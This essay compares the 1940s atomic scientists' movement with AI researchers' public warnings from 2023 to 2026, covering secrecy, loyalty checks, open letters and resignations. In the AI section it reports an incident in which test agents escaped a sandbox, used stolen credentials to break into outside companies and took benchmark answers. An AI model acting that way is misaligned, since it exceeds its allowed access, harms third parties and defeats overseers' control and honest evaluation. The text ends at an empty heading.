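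Secret surveillance could silence only people who knew of it or suspected it, and William Higinbotham, the Federation's chairman, suspected it. In July 1946 Representative Thomas used a House Un-American Activities Committee report on Oak Ridge against the McMahon bill. The report presented some true facts, such as the Oak Ridge scientists' support for world government and their letters to people abroad, in language that made these facts sound sinister. On July 18 Higinbotham warned the Federation's leaders that such attacks might destroy it. He began to distinguish his own views carefully from those of the groups he addressed, and to watch his colleagues for signs of the Communist line.

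Melcher, the director of the National Committee on Atomic Information, was the first to lose his job over suspected Communist sympathies. Some people in the Federation thought his writing followed the Communist line, and in early July he complained of red-baiting. On July 26, according to an FBI informer, people from the movement told Attorney General Tom Clark they feared that Communists were seeking positions in it in order to take it over. The FBI deleted their names, but Wang believes they were Higinbotham and J. H. Rush. Clark offered to have suspects checked. Two days later the committee dismissed Melcher, announcing that it needed someone with better qualifications and a bigger name. Thirteen of its fourteen staff members resigned.

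Condon left the Emergency Committee a week afterward. When Einstein asked him to reconsider, he replied that he did not want to approve or disapprove of Melcher's dismissal. Drueding thinks he left in protest. If so, he hid his opinion even in his letter to Einstein, a sympathetic colleague.

All this happened within two months of Baruch's speech, when international control still seemed possible, so fear changed how the leaders behaved before disappointment could have. It made them police one another, but they kept campaigning for two more years.

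### Loyalty checks and clearances

In March 1947 Truman ordered loyalty investigations of federal civilian employees. An agency could dismiss an employee if it had reasonable grounds to believe the person was disloyal. In April 1951 Truman lowered the standard to reasonable doubt about the employee's loyalty. Scientists who needed secret information for atomic work also had to get a clearance from the Atomic Energy Commission after an FBI investigation.

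The most famous case was that of Condon, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, who had advised McMahon's committee. Thomas, by then chairman of the Un-American Activities Committee, was behind two newspaper stories about him in March 1947. One said that officials were examining his loyalty because he belonged to the American-Soviet Science Society. In March 1948 a subcommittee called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security." It cited his clearance, which was still pending because of a backlog, and his acquaintance with someone a confessed spy had accused of espionage.

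Many scientists defended him openly. The Federation, the American Physical Society and the Harvard physics department all protested, and the Emergency Committee held a well-attended dinner for him in New York. The Atomic Energy Commission cleared him that July, but the suspicion lasted. He left government for a job in industry, and when his work there also required a clearance, he moved to a university.

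Less famous scientists had fewer defenders. John and Hildred Blewett, married physicists, waited seven months to start work at Brookhaven before officials refused them clearance, although they could still do unclassified research. At Robert Vought's hearing in 1948, the board spent much of its time on a 1945 Philadelphia seminar series about the physics of the bomb, which was not among the formal charges. He won, but by then he had taken another job. John Mauchly, a designer of the early computer ENIAC, lost his clearance in January 1950 after someone claimed to have seen his name on a petition for civilian control of atomic energy. Congress had already enacted civilian control, with the President's public support. Mauchly's case is stronger evidence than Condon's that scientists were penalized for political speech, because investigators could also question Condon's personal connections.

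In May 1947 Oppenheimer advised the movement to be more modest, writing to Higinbotham that scientists should stop acting as prophets of doom and remember that they were "intellectuals and not politicians." Despite his own caution, the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance in 1954 over his past associations with Communists, as the Nuclear Museum's *HUAC and the Manhattan Project* (2016) recounts.

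On May 10, 1948, a year after Oppenheimer's letter, four members of the Association of Scientists for Atomic Education proposed sorting its public statements into scientific facts, disputed facts or policies, and individual opinions. Officials making statements of the last two kinds would have to label them and make clear that they were not speaking for the organization. Drueding sees this as the movement accepting its critics' view that scientists should keep out of politics. Two less dramatic explanations are that the association's dependence on tax-deductible gifts gave it a legal reason to avoid taking sides, and that its members could no longer agree on a policy to support. The four members' memo came nine days before Oram's memo about the same disagreement in the Emergency Committee.

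### Research money

Most scientists had returned to university work by 1947, but they still had ties to the government. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the Atomic Energy Commission wanted national laboratories to be the main centers of its research, with nearby universities supplying the scientists. By 1951 the federal government was paying for 60% to 70% of the country's research and development, and universities for 5%, according to estimates in the Federation's 1952 newsletter.

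This gave officials power over people who did not work for them. A professor who lost a clearance might also lose access to the best equipment in the field. The money could change opinions as well as suppress them, since a physicist with a generous contract might sincerely conclude that the government was treating science well. Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a review of Wang's earlier book on the period, points out that most scientists took research money or worked on weapons, and defended themselves by asserting their loyalty instead of questioning the investigations.

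### Changed minds or silence

The best way to tell whether scientists had changed their minds or only stopped saying what they thought would have been to ask them the same question twice, once anonymously and once by name. No such survey survives, but some scientists did speak anonymously. In early 1952 the Federation reported that William Pearlman had collected the private opinions of a number of scientists on the rules that kept foreign colleagues out of the country. All of them deplored the rules, and none would be named. When the University of California demanded loyalty oaths, the English professor George Stewart published a book against them with collaborators who withheld their names for fear of reprisals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1950). These people had plainly not changed their minds. But Pearlman's respondents may have been unusually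 angry, and both cases concerned academic freedom, not the bomb.

On the bomb, there is better evidence of real changes of opinion. When a committee at Oak Ridge began studying world government in November 1945, none of its members supported the idea, but two years of study persuaded them. The chapters that wanted to give up UN ownership in 1949 published their reasons only weeks after the news of the Soviet test, when compromise with Moscow was a risky position to take. In off-the-record talks at Oxford in 1950, Federation members and their British colleagues were as pessimistic as the newsletters had been in public, concluding that politics blocked any agreement and that the technical details were not worth discussing.

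The dispute over an oath for research fellows suggests that scientists were not completely silent. In May 1949 some members of Congress objected that Communists had received Atomic Energy Commission fellowships for unclassified research. Lilienthal, by then the commission's chairman, at first refused to investigate the fellows. The Federation of American Scientists (1949) admitted that he had almost no support from scientists and had to give in. But within days the federation's office sent about 50 telegrams, and at least seven chapters met to organize letters. Some members of Congress said the messages were much like those they had received during the fight over civilian control.

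Scientists who had changed their minds, or were too frightened to sign a letter, would not have responded like that. Many of those who responded apparently needed someone to ask them, as one would expect if the movement had relied on organizers and then run short of money to pay them. Some had also been undecided, since even members of the Federation's administrative committee were late to accept Lilienthal's original position.

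A cascade could also have worked in reverse, with each scientist who fell silent making it safer for others to do the same, but the renewal figures cannot show whether it did. A chemist who let his $5 membership lapse in 1949 may have lost hope in the United Nations, noticed that his friends had left, worried about his security clearance, or forgotten to renew.

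## What made scientists readier to speak: comparing laboratories, ranks and recollections

Like the movement's decline, its rise had several possible causes close together in time. Between August 6 and August 14, 1945, atomic bombs destroyed two cities, the public learned that the bomb existed, and the war ended. Dates alone cannot separate the effects of these events. But scientists at different laboratories and of different ranks experienced them under different conditions, so comparing these groups gives some idea of what made them readier to speak.

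### Chicago and Los Alamos before Hiroshima

Scientists at the Met Lab in Chicago had written a formal dissent by June 1945, while those at Los Alamos wrote none during the war. *Oppenheimer*, Thorpe's sociological biography (2006), gives several reasons. The Chicago scientists had Szilard and Franck to lead them, and they worked at a university in a large city, under looser restrictions. They had less work left by then, because the chemical company DuPont had taken over plutonium production. They also resented how DuPont ran the program, which made them less inclined to trust the project's leaders.

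Workload is the easiest difference to document. In the summer of 1944, tests at Los Alamos showed that reactor-made plutonium would detonate too early in the planned bomb. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around a much harder design, and from March 1945 the Cowpuncher Committee met weekly to keep everyone on schedule. McAllister Hull, a soldier who supervised explosives casting, slept on his desk in the weeks before the July test. The physicist Bernard Feld remembered days of 15 hours or more and "a kind of tunnel vision." Oppenheimer later said that the laboratory never worked harder than between Germany's surrender and the bombing of Japan.

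The work may have changed people's opinions as well as taking up their time. Victor Weisskopf, a physicist at Los Alamos, had secretly hoped that the bomb would prove impossible, but found his misgivings fading as he became absorbed in building it. Szilard suspected something similar, writing to Oppenheimer in May 1945 that people who had worked so hard on the bomb would naturally lean toward wanting it used. If they were right, Los Alamos was quiet partly because its scientists had fewer objections, not only because each was waiting for others to speak.

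Some people at Los Alamos did find time for politics. In late 1944 or early 1945 the physicist Robert Wilson called a meeting on "The Impact of the Gadget on Civilization" (the gadget was the bomb). Oppenheimer warned him that it would cause trouble with the security officers, then came anyway and dominated the discussion. He argued that they should work even harder, so that the founders of the United Nations would know the weapon was real and could plan for it. By Wilson's account, nobody suggested that the work was wrong or that they should leave. Oppenheimer used Bohr's hopes for international control to argue for working faster, and an audience that shared those hopes had little reason to dissent.

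A letter from the time supports these recollections. In September 1944 Captain William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of ordnance at Los Alamos, warned Groves about "tender souls" who might hope that nobody would ever use the bomb in battle. He added that nobody at Los Alamos was expressing this hope. Thorpe thinks he had Chicago in mind. (When Groves said in March 1945 that he had heard no rumors of anyone flinching, he had therefore at least received a warning.)

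Historians disagree about which laboratories had the stricter rules. Thorpe describes Los Alamos as more restricted than Chicago and Oak Ridge, while Drueding describes it as less restricted. Thorpe seems to be thinking of Los Alamos's isolation from the outside world, and Drueding of its scientists' freedom to talk to one another.

Freedom to talk inside the laboratory was not enough to produce dissent. Los Alamos allowed more of it than Chicago did, but its scientists were not the first to dissent. Their freedom to discuss physics did not extend very far into politics. The metallurgist Edward Hammel told Thorpe that Oppenheimer had banned political activity because it took time from the program. At Chicago, the stricter rules may have encouraged dissent by giving scientists something to resent.

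Scientists at Clinton Laboratories in Oak Ridge, a third case, signed petitions in July 1945, although they worked in an isolated Army town and had nobody of Franck's standing to lead them. So scientists did not need a large city or a respected senior dissenter to speak up, and Los Alamos looks more like the exception than Chicago does. But the Oak Ridge scientists were responding to a text from Chicago and might not have written anything without it. Most people at Los Alamos never had the chance to sign that text.

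### Matt Price's argument

In *Roots of Dissent*, a 1995 article in *Isis*, the historian Matt Price looks for the origins of the Franck report inside the Met Lab. Eilbert notes that Price traces the report's political arguments to the Jeffries report of 1944, and Thorpe draws on Price to explain why Chicago's scientists objected first. On this account, their dissent grew out of earlier arguments about the future of atomic research and who should control it.

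The Met Lab's history explains better than individual conscience why so many objectors came from that one laboratory, since every site presumably had people with strong consciences. But it is hard to say which part of that history mattered most, because DuPont's takeover gave the scientists both a grievance and free time, and either could have led them to write memoranda.

Losing control of their work was probably not enough to make scientists speak out unless they also had free time. At Los Alamos, the physicist Seth Neddermeyer had pioneered the method used in the plutonium bomb. In June 1944 Oppenheimer put someone else in charge of it because Neddermeyer ran the research too much like an academic. Neddermeyer stayed bitter, but Thorpe records no political protest from him. One man's case is weak evidence, though, because members of a whole laboratory can discuss their complaints together.

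Uncertainty about postwar jobs could have made scientists more willing to speak or less. The Met Lab was running out of wartime work, so its scientists had a practical reason to plan ahead, and the Jeffries report was partly a plan for their field. But according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos in 1944, thought some colleagues with doubts stayed because they worried about their careers. Scientists who were nervous about their jobs might therefore have been glad to help plan the future of atomic research but unwilling to annoy the people who would pay for it.

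### Trust in Oppenheimer after the war

Once the war was over, the scientists at Los Alamos were no longer slow to speak out. They founded the first of the associations, and by September 7 they had prepared a statement for publication that called for international control. Almost every civilian scientist at the laboratory signed it. Oppenheimer sent it to Washington for approval, and the War Department classified it.

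The Los Alamos scientists tried to speak publicly as a group 26 days before the May-Johnson bill appeared, but the government stopped them. The public silence that September was therefore partly involuntary.

They could have tried again, but Oppenheimer persuaded them to wait. He told them that a group statement would be "a breach of faith with the administration" and that he would give up his work in Washington if they released one. On September 28 the association's chairman, William Higinbotham, urged members to "go along with Oppie and the administration," and they agreed to say nothing until Truman announced his policy.

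The clearest comparison between the laboratories is their response to the May-Johnson bill. Oppenheimer brought a copy to the executive committee of the Los Alamos association on October 7, about two days before Szilard's copies reached Chicago. The committee disliked the bill at first, but by the end of the session it had voted unanimously to endorse it. Scientists in Chicago read the same bill and began to fight it. Trust in Oppenheimer is the best remaining explanation for why Los Alamos was slower to object, since the committee had the bill first and the wartime pressure of work had ended.

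That trust came partly from the freedom to talk inside the laboratory. *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000) collected scientists' descriptions of him and found that he came to stand for an open and equal way of working. The scientists were grateful for this and believed he would represent them well. Those at Chicago and Oak Ridge had spent the war under stricter rules, and Drueding thinks this left them suspicious of military control. The wartime freedom to talk at Los Alamos therefore made its scientists more willing to keep quiet when Oppenheimer asked.

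A respected senior scientist could raise or lower many colleagues' thresholds for speaking at once. Franck made dissent safer for younger colleagues by putting his name to it. Oppenheimer raised thresholds at Los Alamos, since anyone who spoke publicly would be going against him as well as the Army. Wilson did so anyway. By his own later account, he mailed a version of the classified statement to the *New York Times*, which put it on the front page. He considered this a serious violation of security, but nobody challenged him over it.

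### Advisers and the rank and file

Historians often describe the movement as a revolt of the young. Von Hippel, for example, writes of a temporary split between senior and younger scientists over the May-Johnson bill. Few of the Federation's delegates in Washington in November 1945 were 35 or older, and Drueding writes that most were between 29 and 32.

But nearly everyone on the project was young. Thorpe and Shapin give the average age of the scientists at Los Alamos as 29 by some calculations and 24 by others. If the other sites were similar, the delegates were about as old as their colleagues or a little older, so their ages are no evidence that younger scientists were readier to speak.

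Access to government explains the split better than seniority does. Franck, who was in his early sixties, and Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate, both spoke out, and neither was on the Scientific Panel. Oppenheimer, about twenty years younger than Franck, was on the panel and tried to keep his colleagues quiet. Arthur Compton, another member, complained to his brother Karl in early October that some of "our scientific boys" had confused matters by taking their views to congressmen.

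An adviser had less need to speak in public because he could hope to persuade officials in private. He also had more to lose, since officials might stop listening to him if he spoke out. Rank-and-file scientists had no such influence to lose, but they could rely on the advisers to speak for them, as the rank and file at Los Alamos did for several weeks.

The scientists had a weaker channel to the government than they knew. When they wanted to protest to the Interim Committee in late September about a speech by Groves, Oppenheimer told his deputy that the committee was "largely defunct." He later admitted that the panel "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan" when it advised on using the bomb. Once scientists learned how little their representatives could do, they had less reason to wait for them. Herbert Anderson, for example, lost confidence in the panel that October.

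The comparison between ranks has a serious weakness because the government chose its advisers and may have picked people who already agreed with it. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes Compton's politics as very different from Franck's. Compton admired Groves for believing that the United States was the best available means of serving mankind, and in 1946 he proposed that a world police force keep the peace with atomic bombs. He would probably have sided with the government even if he had never advised it.

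Oppenheimer is better evidence that access to officials itself mattered. He shared the rank-and-file scientists' hopes for international control but opposed their group statement because it would harm his relations with the administration.

### Ranking the causes

The table ranks the possible causes by how much they seem to have lowered scientists' thresholds for speaking in public. The first three places are fairly secure, but the order of the rest is closer to a guess.

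| Rank | Change | What supports it | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bomb's existence stopped being secret | Before August 6, 1945, worried scientists kept to official channels; Szilard was trying to publish his petition within days | The news of Hiroshima arrived at the same moment |
| 2 | The war ended | The busiest laboratory, Los Alamos, organized 16 days after Japan surrendered | Secrecy had ended only eight days before the surrender |
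| 3 | Scientists had a bill to oppose | Several were working in Washington within two weeks | Los Alamos scientists had tried to publish a statement earlier, and their committee at first endorsed the bill |
| 4 | Colleagues had already organized | Many scientists from outside the project joined only after the site associations had set an example | The fight over the bill was drawing them in at the same time |
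| 5 | Physicists gained prestige | Reporters and members of Congress wanted to meet them | The most prestigious advisers stayed out of the associations |
| 6 | The bomb worked | Nobody could dismiss the danger as speculation any more | Chicago's scientists objected before the July test, and those at Los Alamos did not organize after it until the war had ended |
| 7 | Good jobs opened elsewhere | A scientist with a university post depended less on the Army | Los Alamos scientists signed their statement while they still worked there |
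| 8 | Scientists felt guilty | Some, including Wilson, were horrified by Hiroshima | Franck and Szilard had objected before the bomb killed anyone |

The effects of the end of secrecy and the end of the war are hard to separate at Los Alamos. At Chicago, many scientists had spare time while both the war and the secrecy continued, and they wrote memoranda but did not go to the newspapers. This suggests that free time was enough to get scientists talking to one another, but that they needed the end of secrecy, the end of the war, or both before they would talk to the public. Secrecy ranks first because it could stop someone like Szilard, who was ready to speak whether or not the war was over.

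The bill mattered more than the example of organized colleagues because it also removed the main argument for silence. Oppenheimer had asked the scientists to wait for the administration's policy, and they got it on October 3. Still, the bill would have met only scattered complaints without the associations, which would have had nothing urgent to ask Congress for if there had been no bill.

Prestige did more to win the scientists an audience than to make them willing to speak. In a talk reported by Popkin (2017), the historian Daniel Kevles said the bomb dramatically enhanced physicists' role in society. Von Hippel describes congressmen and journalists as eager to meet the young scientists who came to Washington. Someone who expects to be heard has more reason to speak, so prestige must have had some effect on their willingness. But every physicist gained it at once, so there is no group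 without it to compare them with.

Guilt ranks last even though it is probably the most popular explanation. Oppenheimer told Truman that he had blood on his hands, and writers have often taken this as typical. Thorpe calls the idea of collective guilt a misconception and thinks most of the scientists felt optimistic and proud of their work. The physicist Freeman Dyson met many young veterans of the project at Cornell in the late 1940s and thought they had "no sense of guilt." He wrote that Los Alamos had been "a great lark" for them. Guilt may still explain why a few scientists, such as Wilson, needed no encouragement from others to speak out. Wilson said that the news from Hiroshima changed his life.

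### How far to trust the testimony

Much of the evidence about motives comes from people who took part. Alice Kimball Smith, who wrote the standard history, was one of them. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, she moved to Los Alamos in 1943 with her husband Cyril, a metallurgist, and became friendly with the Oppenheimers. After the war she was assistant editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Her husband had sat on the Cowpuncher Committee, which set the pace of work that left Los Alamos little time for politics.

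Smith's 1965 book, *A Peril and a Hope*, is detailed and draws on both archives and interviews, but Drueding finds it uncritical. Smith called Oppenheimer "a very helpful elder statesman" to the movement. Drueding thinks this is far too kind to someone who kept trying to quiet the scientists, and the events at Los Alamos in September and October support Drueding's view.

Later historians depend on Smith, which is a less obvious problem. Drueding could not see many of Smith's sources and took most of her account of the May-Johnson fight from Smith's book. Thorpe cites it repeatedly for events at Los Alamos. When all three agree, Drueding and Thorpe may be repeating Smith's reading, much as later speakers in an information cascade add little new evidence. Price had this kind of problem in mind when he wrote that the movement "came to tell its own story."

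Eilbert finds the same influence in the archives. The box that holds Franck's copy of his report also contains half a dozen notes by Smith, dated 1958, which identify who wrote certain scraps of paper and sometimes add what that person remembered about them. The papers of Franck and other professors reached the University of Chicago informally, with private and professional documents mixed and their original order lost. Eilbert thinks this encourages historians to explain a document by its author's personality and conscience, and to overlook the institution where he worked. He does not accuse anyone of doing it on purpose.

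His criticism is fair, but other files have the opposite bias. His own account of postwar atomic research relies heavily on the records of the university president's office, which are mostly about contracts, budgets and management. A historian who reads those will naturally find institutional causes. Chicago's archives also contain little from the Met Lab's engineers, some of whom the academic scientists treated as subordinates. Historians' accounts of opinion at the Met Lab may therefore describe mainly what its professors thought.

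Memories could also become more moral with time. Oppenheimer is famous for saying that the July test reminded him of a line from Hindu scripture, "I am become death, the shatterer of worlds." Thorpe finds no published version of this before 1948. In September 1945 the reporter William Laurence quoted Oppenheimer calling the test terrifying but adding that many boys would owe their lives to the bomb. In 1959 Laurence wrote that he had heard the scripture from Oppenheimer on the day of the test. Oppenheimer's brother Frank, who was with him at the test, thought they had simply said, "It worked."

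This criticism does not undermine the main differences between the laboratories, because the evidence for them comes from dated documents. The Franck report and Parsons's letter show where people were objecting during the war and where they were not. Notes of the September 28 meeting record the Los Alamos scientists' decision to trust Oppenheimer. Price's explanation of the Chicago dissent also holds up, because the Jeffries report does not depend on later recollections. However, the documents cannot show how much of the dissent came from resentment and how much from free time.

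Much less is known about how people at Los Alamos privately felt about using the bomb. Wilson and Weisskopf described their feelings long afterward, and Wilson admitted that he did not clearly remember who had come to his own meeting. Their memories alone cannot show whether their colleagues hid doubts or never had any.

If the surviving papers and memoirs exaggerate the role of conscience, guilt probably mattered even less than they suggest, which would strengthen the case for ranking it low.

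## What AI researchers have said in public, 2023 to 2026

Public warnings from people inside AI companies go back only to about 2023, so many of them still have timestamps and signature counts. Most are joint letters, resignations or posts on the social network X. The most common warning is that AI could escape human control and kill everyone, though some employees have instead warned about military use or manipulation.

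### From the extinction statement to the "right to warn"

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, starts the record with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Time reported that hundreds of scientists and other experts signed it, including Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. After that, employees of those companies who warned that AI might cause human extinction were repeating a concern their chief executives had endorsed.

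Criticizing OpenAI was riskier. In May 2024 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned, as did Jan Leike, who worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized, and the company dropped the terms.

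On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism about risk, to let employees report concerns anonymously to boards and regulators, and to protect people who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

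Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has barred developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. It also bars contracts that forbid such reports. But the Act covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it does little for researchers who train models. Nor does it protect a post on X or a conversation with a reporter.

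### Resignations and a letter on military use

In February 2026 at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week and made a point of saying why, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril." CNN (2026) reported that a researcher leaving OpenAI warned about its technology's potential to manipulate users. Their reasons varied, so the timing is weak evidence that they were all reacting to the same danger.

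At the end of the month, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided." The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The signers asked their executives to keep the same limits. They argued that the government was counting on each company's fear that another would give in, and that this could work only while employees did not know where those at other companies stood. The hundreds who signed were trying to create common knowledge across rival companies, but about the use of existing models rather than the danger from future ones.

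### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a locked test environment and broken into outside companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, on a cybersecurity benchmark. The models found a previously unknown flaw that gave them internet access. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the benchmark. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

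The agents got into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

The incident gave employees at every company something specific to worry about, but industry leaders were already expressing more concern in public. On June 4 Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It said its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and that AI might be getting close to building its own successors without much human oversight.

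### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." They wrote that AI capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

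The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the wording was as strong as it could be without losing important signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, was glad the statement existed but thought it played down the danger. He compared it to a joint statement by engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse, which begins by saying that the bridge could make commuting much better.

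The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer; and three other Anthropic co-founders. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed, as did Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI unit, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said that the world would at some point need to pace AI progress and that the company hoped to contribute to that work. On July 29 Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language.

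Most employees of these companies therefore ran little risk by signing, and some may have signed partly to please their managers. The letter is evidence of what employees were ready to say with their employers' approval, but weaker evidence of how many would have defied their employers.

The break-in probably added signers, but it may not have prompted the letter, which does not mention it. The organizers would have needed time to agree on wording with people at rival companies and to collect more than a thousand names, so they could have started before July 21.

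SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that the list had 1,134 names by the end of the first day. It had 1,224 the next day, according to thezvi, and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), an increase of 190 names, or about 17%, after the first day. If many employees had been waiting to see who else would sign in public, the increase would probably have been larger. But the organizers may have shown people the names they had already collected, in which case hesitant employees could have decided before the list came out.

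In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the first day's list that gives the number of signers from each employer. The researcher Andrew Trask made a slightly later count, which thezvi reproduces, and compared it with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Names on the copied list | Names in Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
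| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not counted | not counted | not counted |

Trask's percentages are rough, because he counted names by searching the web page and LinkedIn profiles are often out of date, but the differences are large enough to be meaningful. Anthropic employees signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI employees and five times the rate of Google employees. Anthropic may have attracted more worried people, or its employees may have found it easier to sign because their chief executive had. The organizers also seem to have approached mainly senior people, so the share of all staff who signed understates the share who agreed when asked.

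### What the signers meant

Seventy of the first 1,134 signers left public comments, and a few said they wanted people to know one another's views. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for ways to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at different labs, in both China and the United States, see that the others also think they need to slow down.

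Klingner was reading more into the signatures than the text supports. Signers had agreed that the world should have the tools to slow down, and some of the other comments show that a person could agree to this without wanting to use them. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that a badly planned attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted it planned properly. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead. Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, called his endorsement conflicted because he distrusted what governments might do with such powerful technology.

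Others went much further than the text. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban in the near future. David Clyde, who trains models there, said he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making catastrophe more likely.

An employee could learn from the list that colleagues shared some concern, but not how strong it was. The 94% who left no comment could have agreed with Hadfield or with Clyde.

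### Jacob Coxon's resignation

By early September the argument had moved from tools for slowing down to whether to slow down. OpenAI had just released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an "existential debate" inside the company about how fast to go. Financial News' *OpenAI at odds* (2026) reports that Pachocki published an essay on September 6 calling for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI published a report the same day on how it was speeding up its research. Two days later Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted that for the first time he was asking himself whether things were moving too fast, and that he was not sure.

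On September 8, a few hours after Clark's post, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives." He had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July.

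Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He was answering the suspicion that talk of doom is meant to make the company look powerful and raise its value. This is a good answer regarding his Anthropic shares, but he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would have to. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate, though not fake, given the pressure they were under.

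He said that colleagues building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Many executives and senior researchers phrased things carefully for the press, he wrote, but "I hear the same people express fear privately." If this was true, people in the industry were more worried than they said in public.

Colleagues began to back him within an hour and a half. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces several of their posts with the times, so readers can see who was answering whom.

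| Person | Employer | Time after Coxon's post | What the post responded to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | 1 hour 23 minutes | Coxon |
| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI | 4 hours 38 minutes | Hubinger |
| Anna Wang | Anthropic, formerly Google DeepMind | 16 hours 11 minutes | Coxon |
| Drake Thomas | Anthropic | 21 hours 20 minutes | Another user |
| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June | Within about two days | Coxon |

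Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Wang said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Thomas wrote that he and many colleagues were scared, were not marketing anything, and would give up their equity for a slightly better chance of survival.

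Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate," according to Lichtenberg. Samuel Marks, also a safety researcher at the company, said in a thread that more senior employees were more concerned, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). About a week later, CNN reported that dozens of people in the industry had publicly supported Coxon, according to a summary in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

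Coxon's post clearly prompted many of these, since they quoted it or named him. Hubinger, the second person to speak, also had an influence, since Wolfe quoted him. But Coxon's post did not make it possible for Hubinger and Wolfe to express concern, because both had already done so by signing in July. Wolfe had also published a comment with his signature about the risk of losing meaningful human oversight. In September they spoke more bluntly, and Hubinger gave a number. That step may well have been easier after Coxon had taken it.

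Speaking publicly was also fairly safe by then. Amodei had signed both the 2023 statement and the July letter, and he soon said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). He then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building, with independent watchdogs inside the companies. CNN reported that Altman and Elon Musk accepted the watchdog proposal.

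### Why this warning spread

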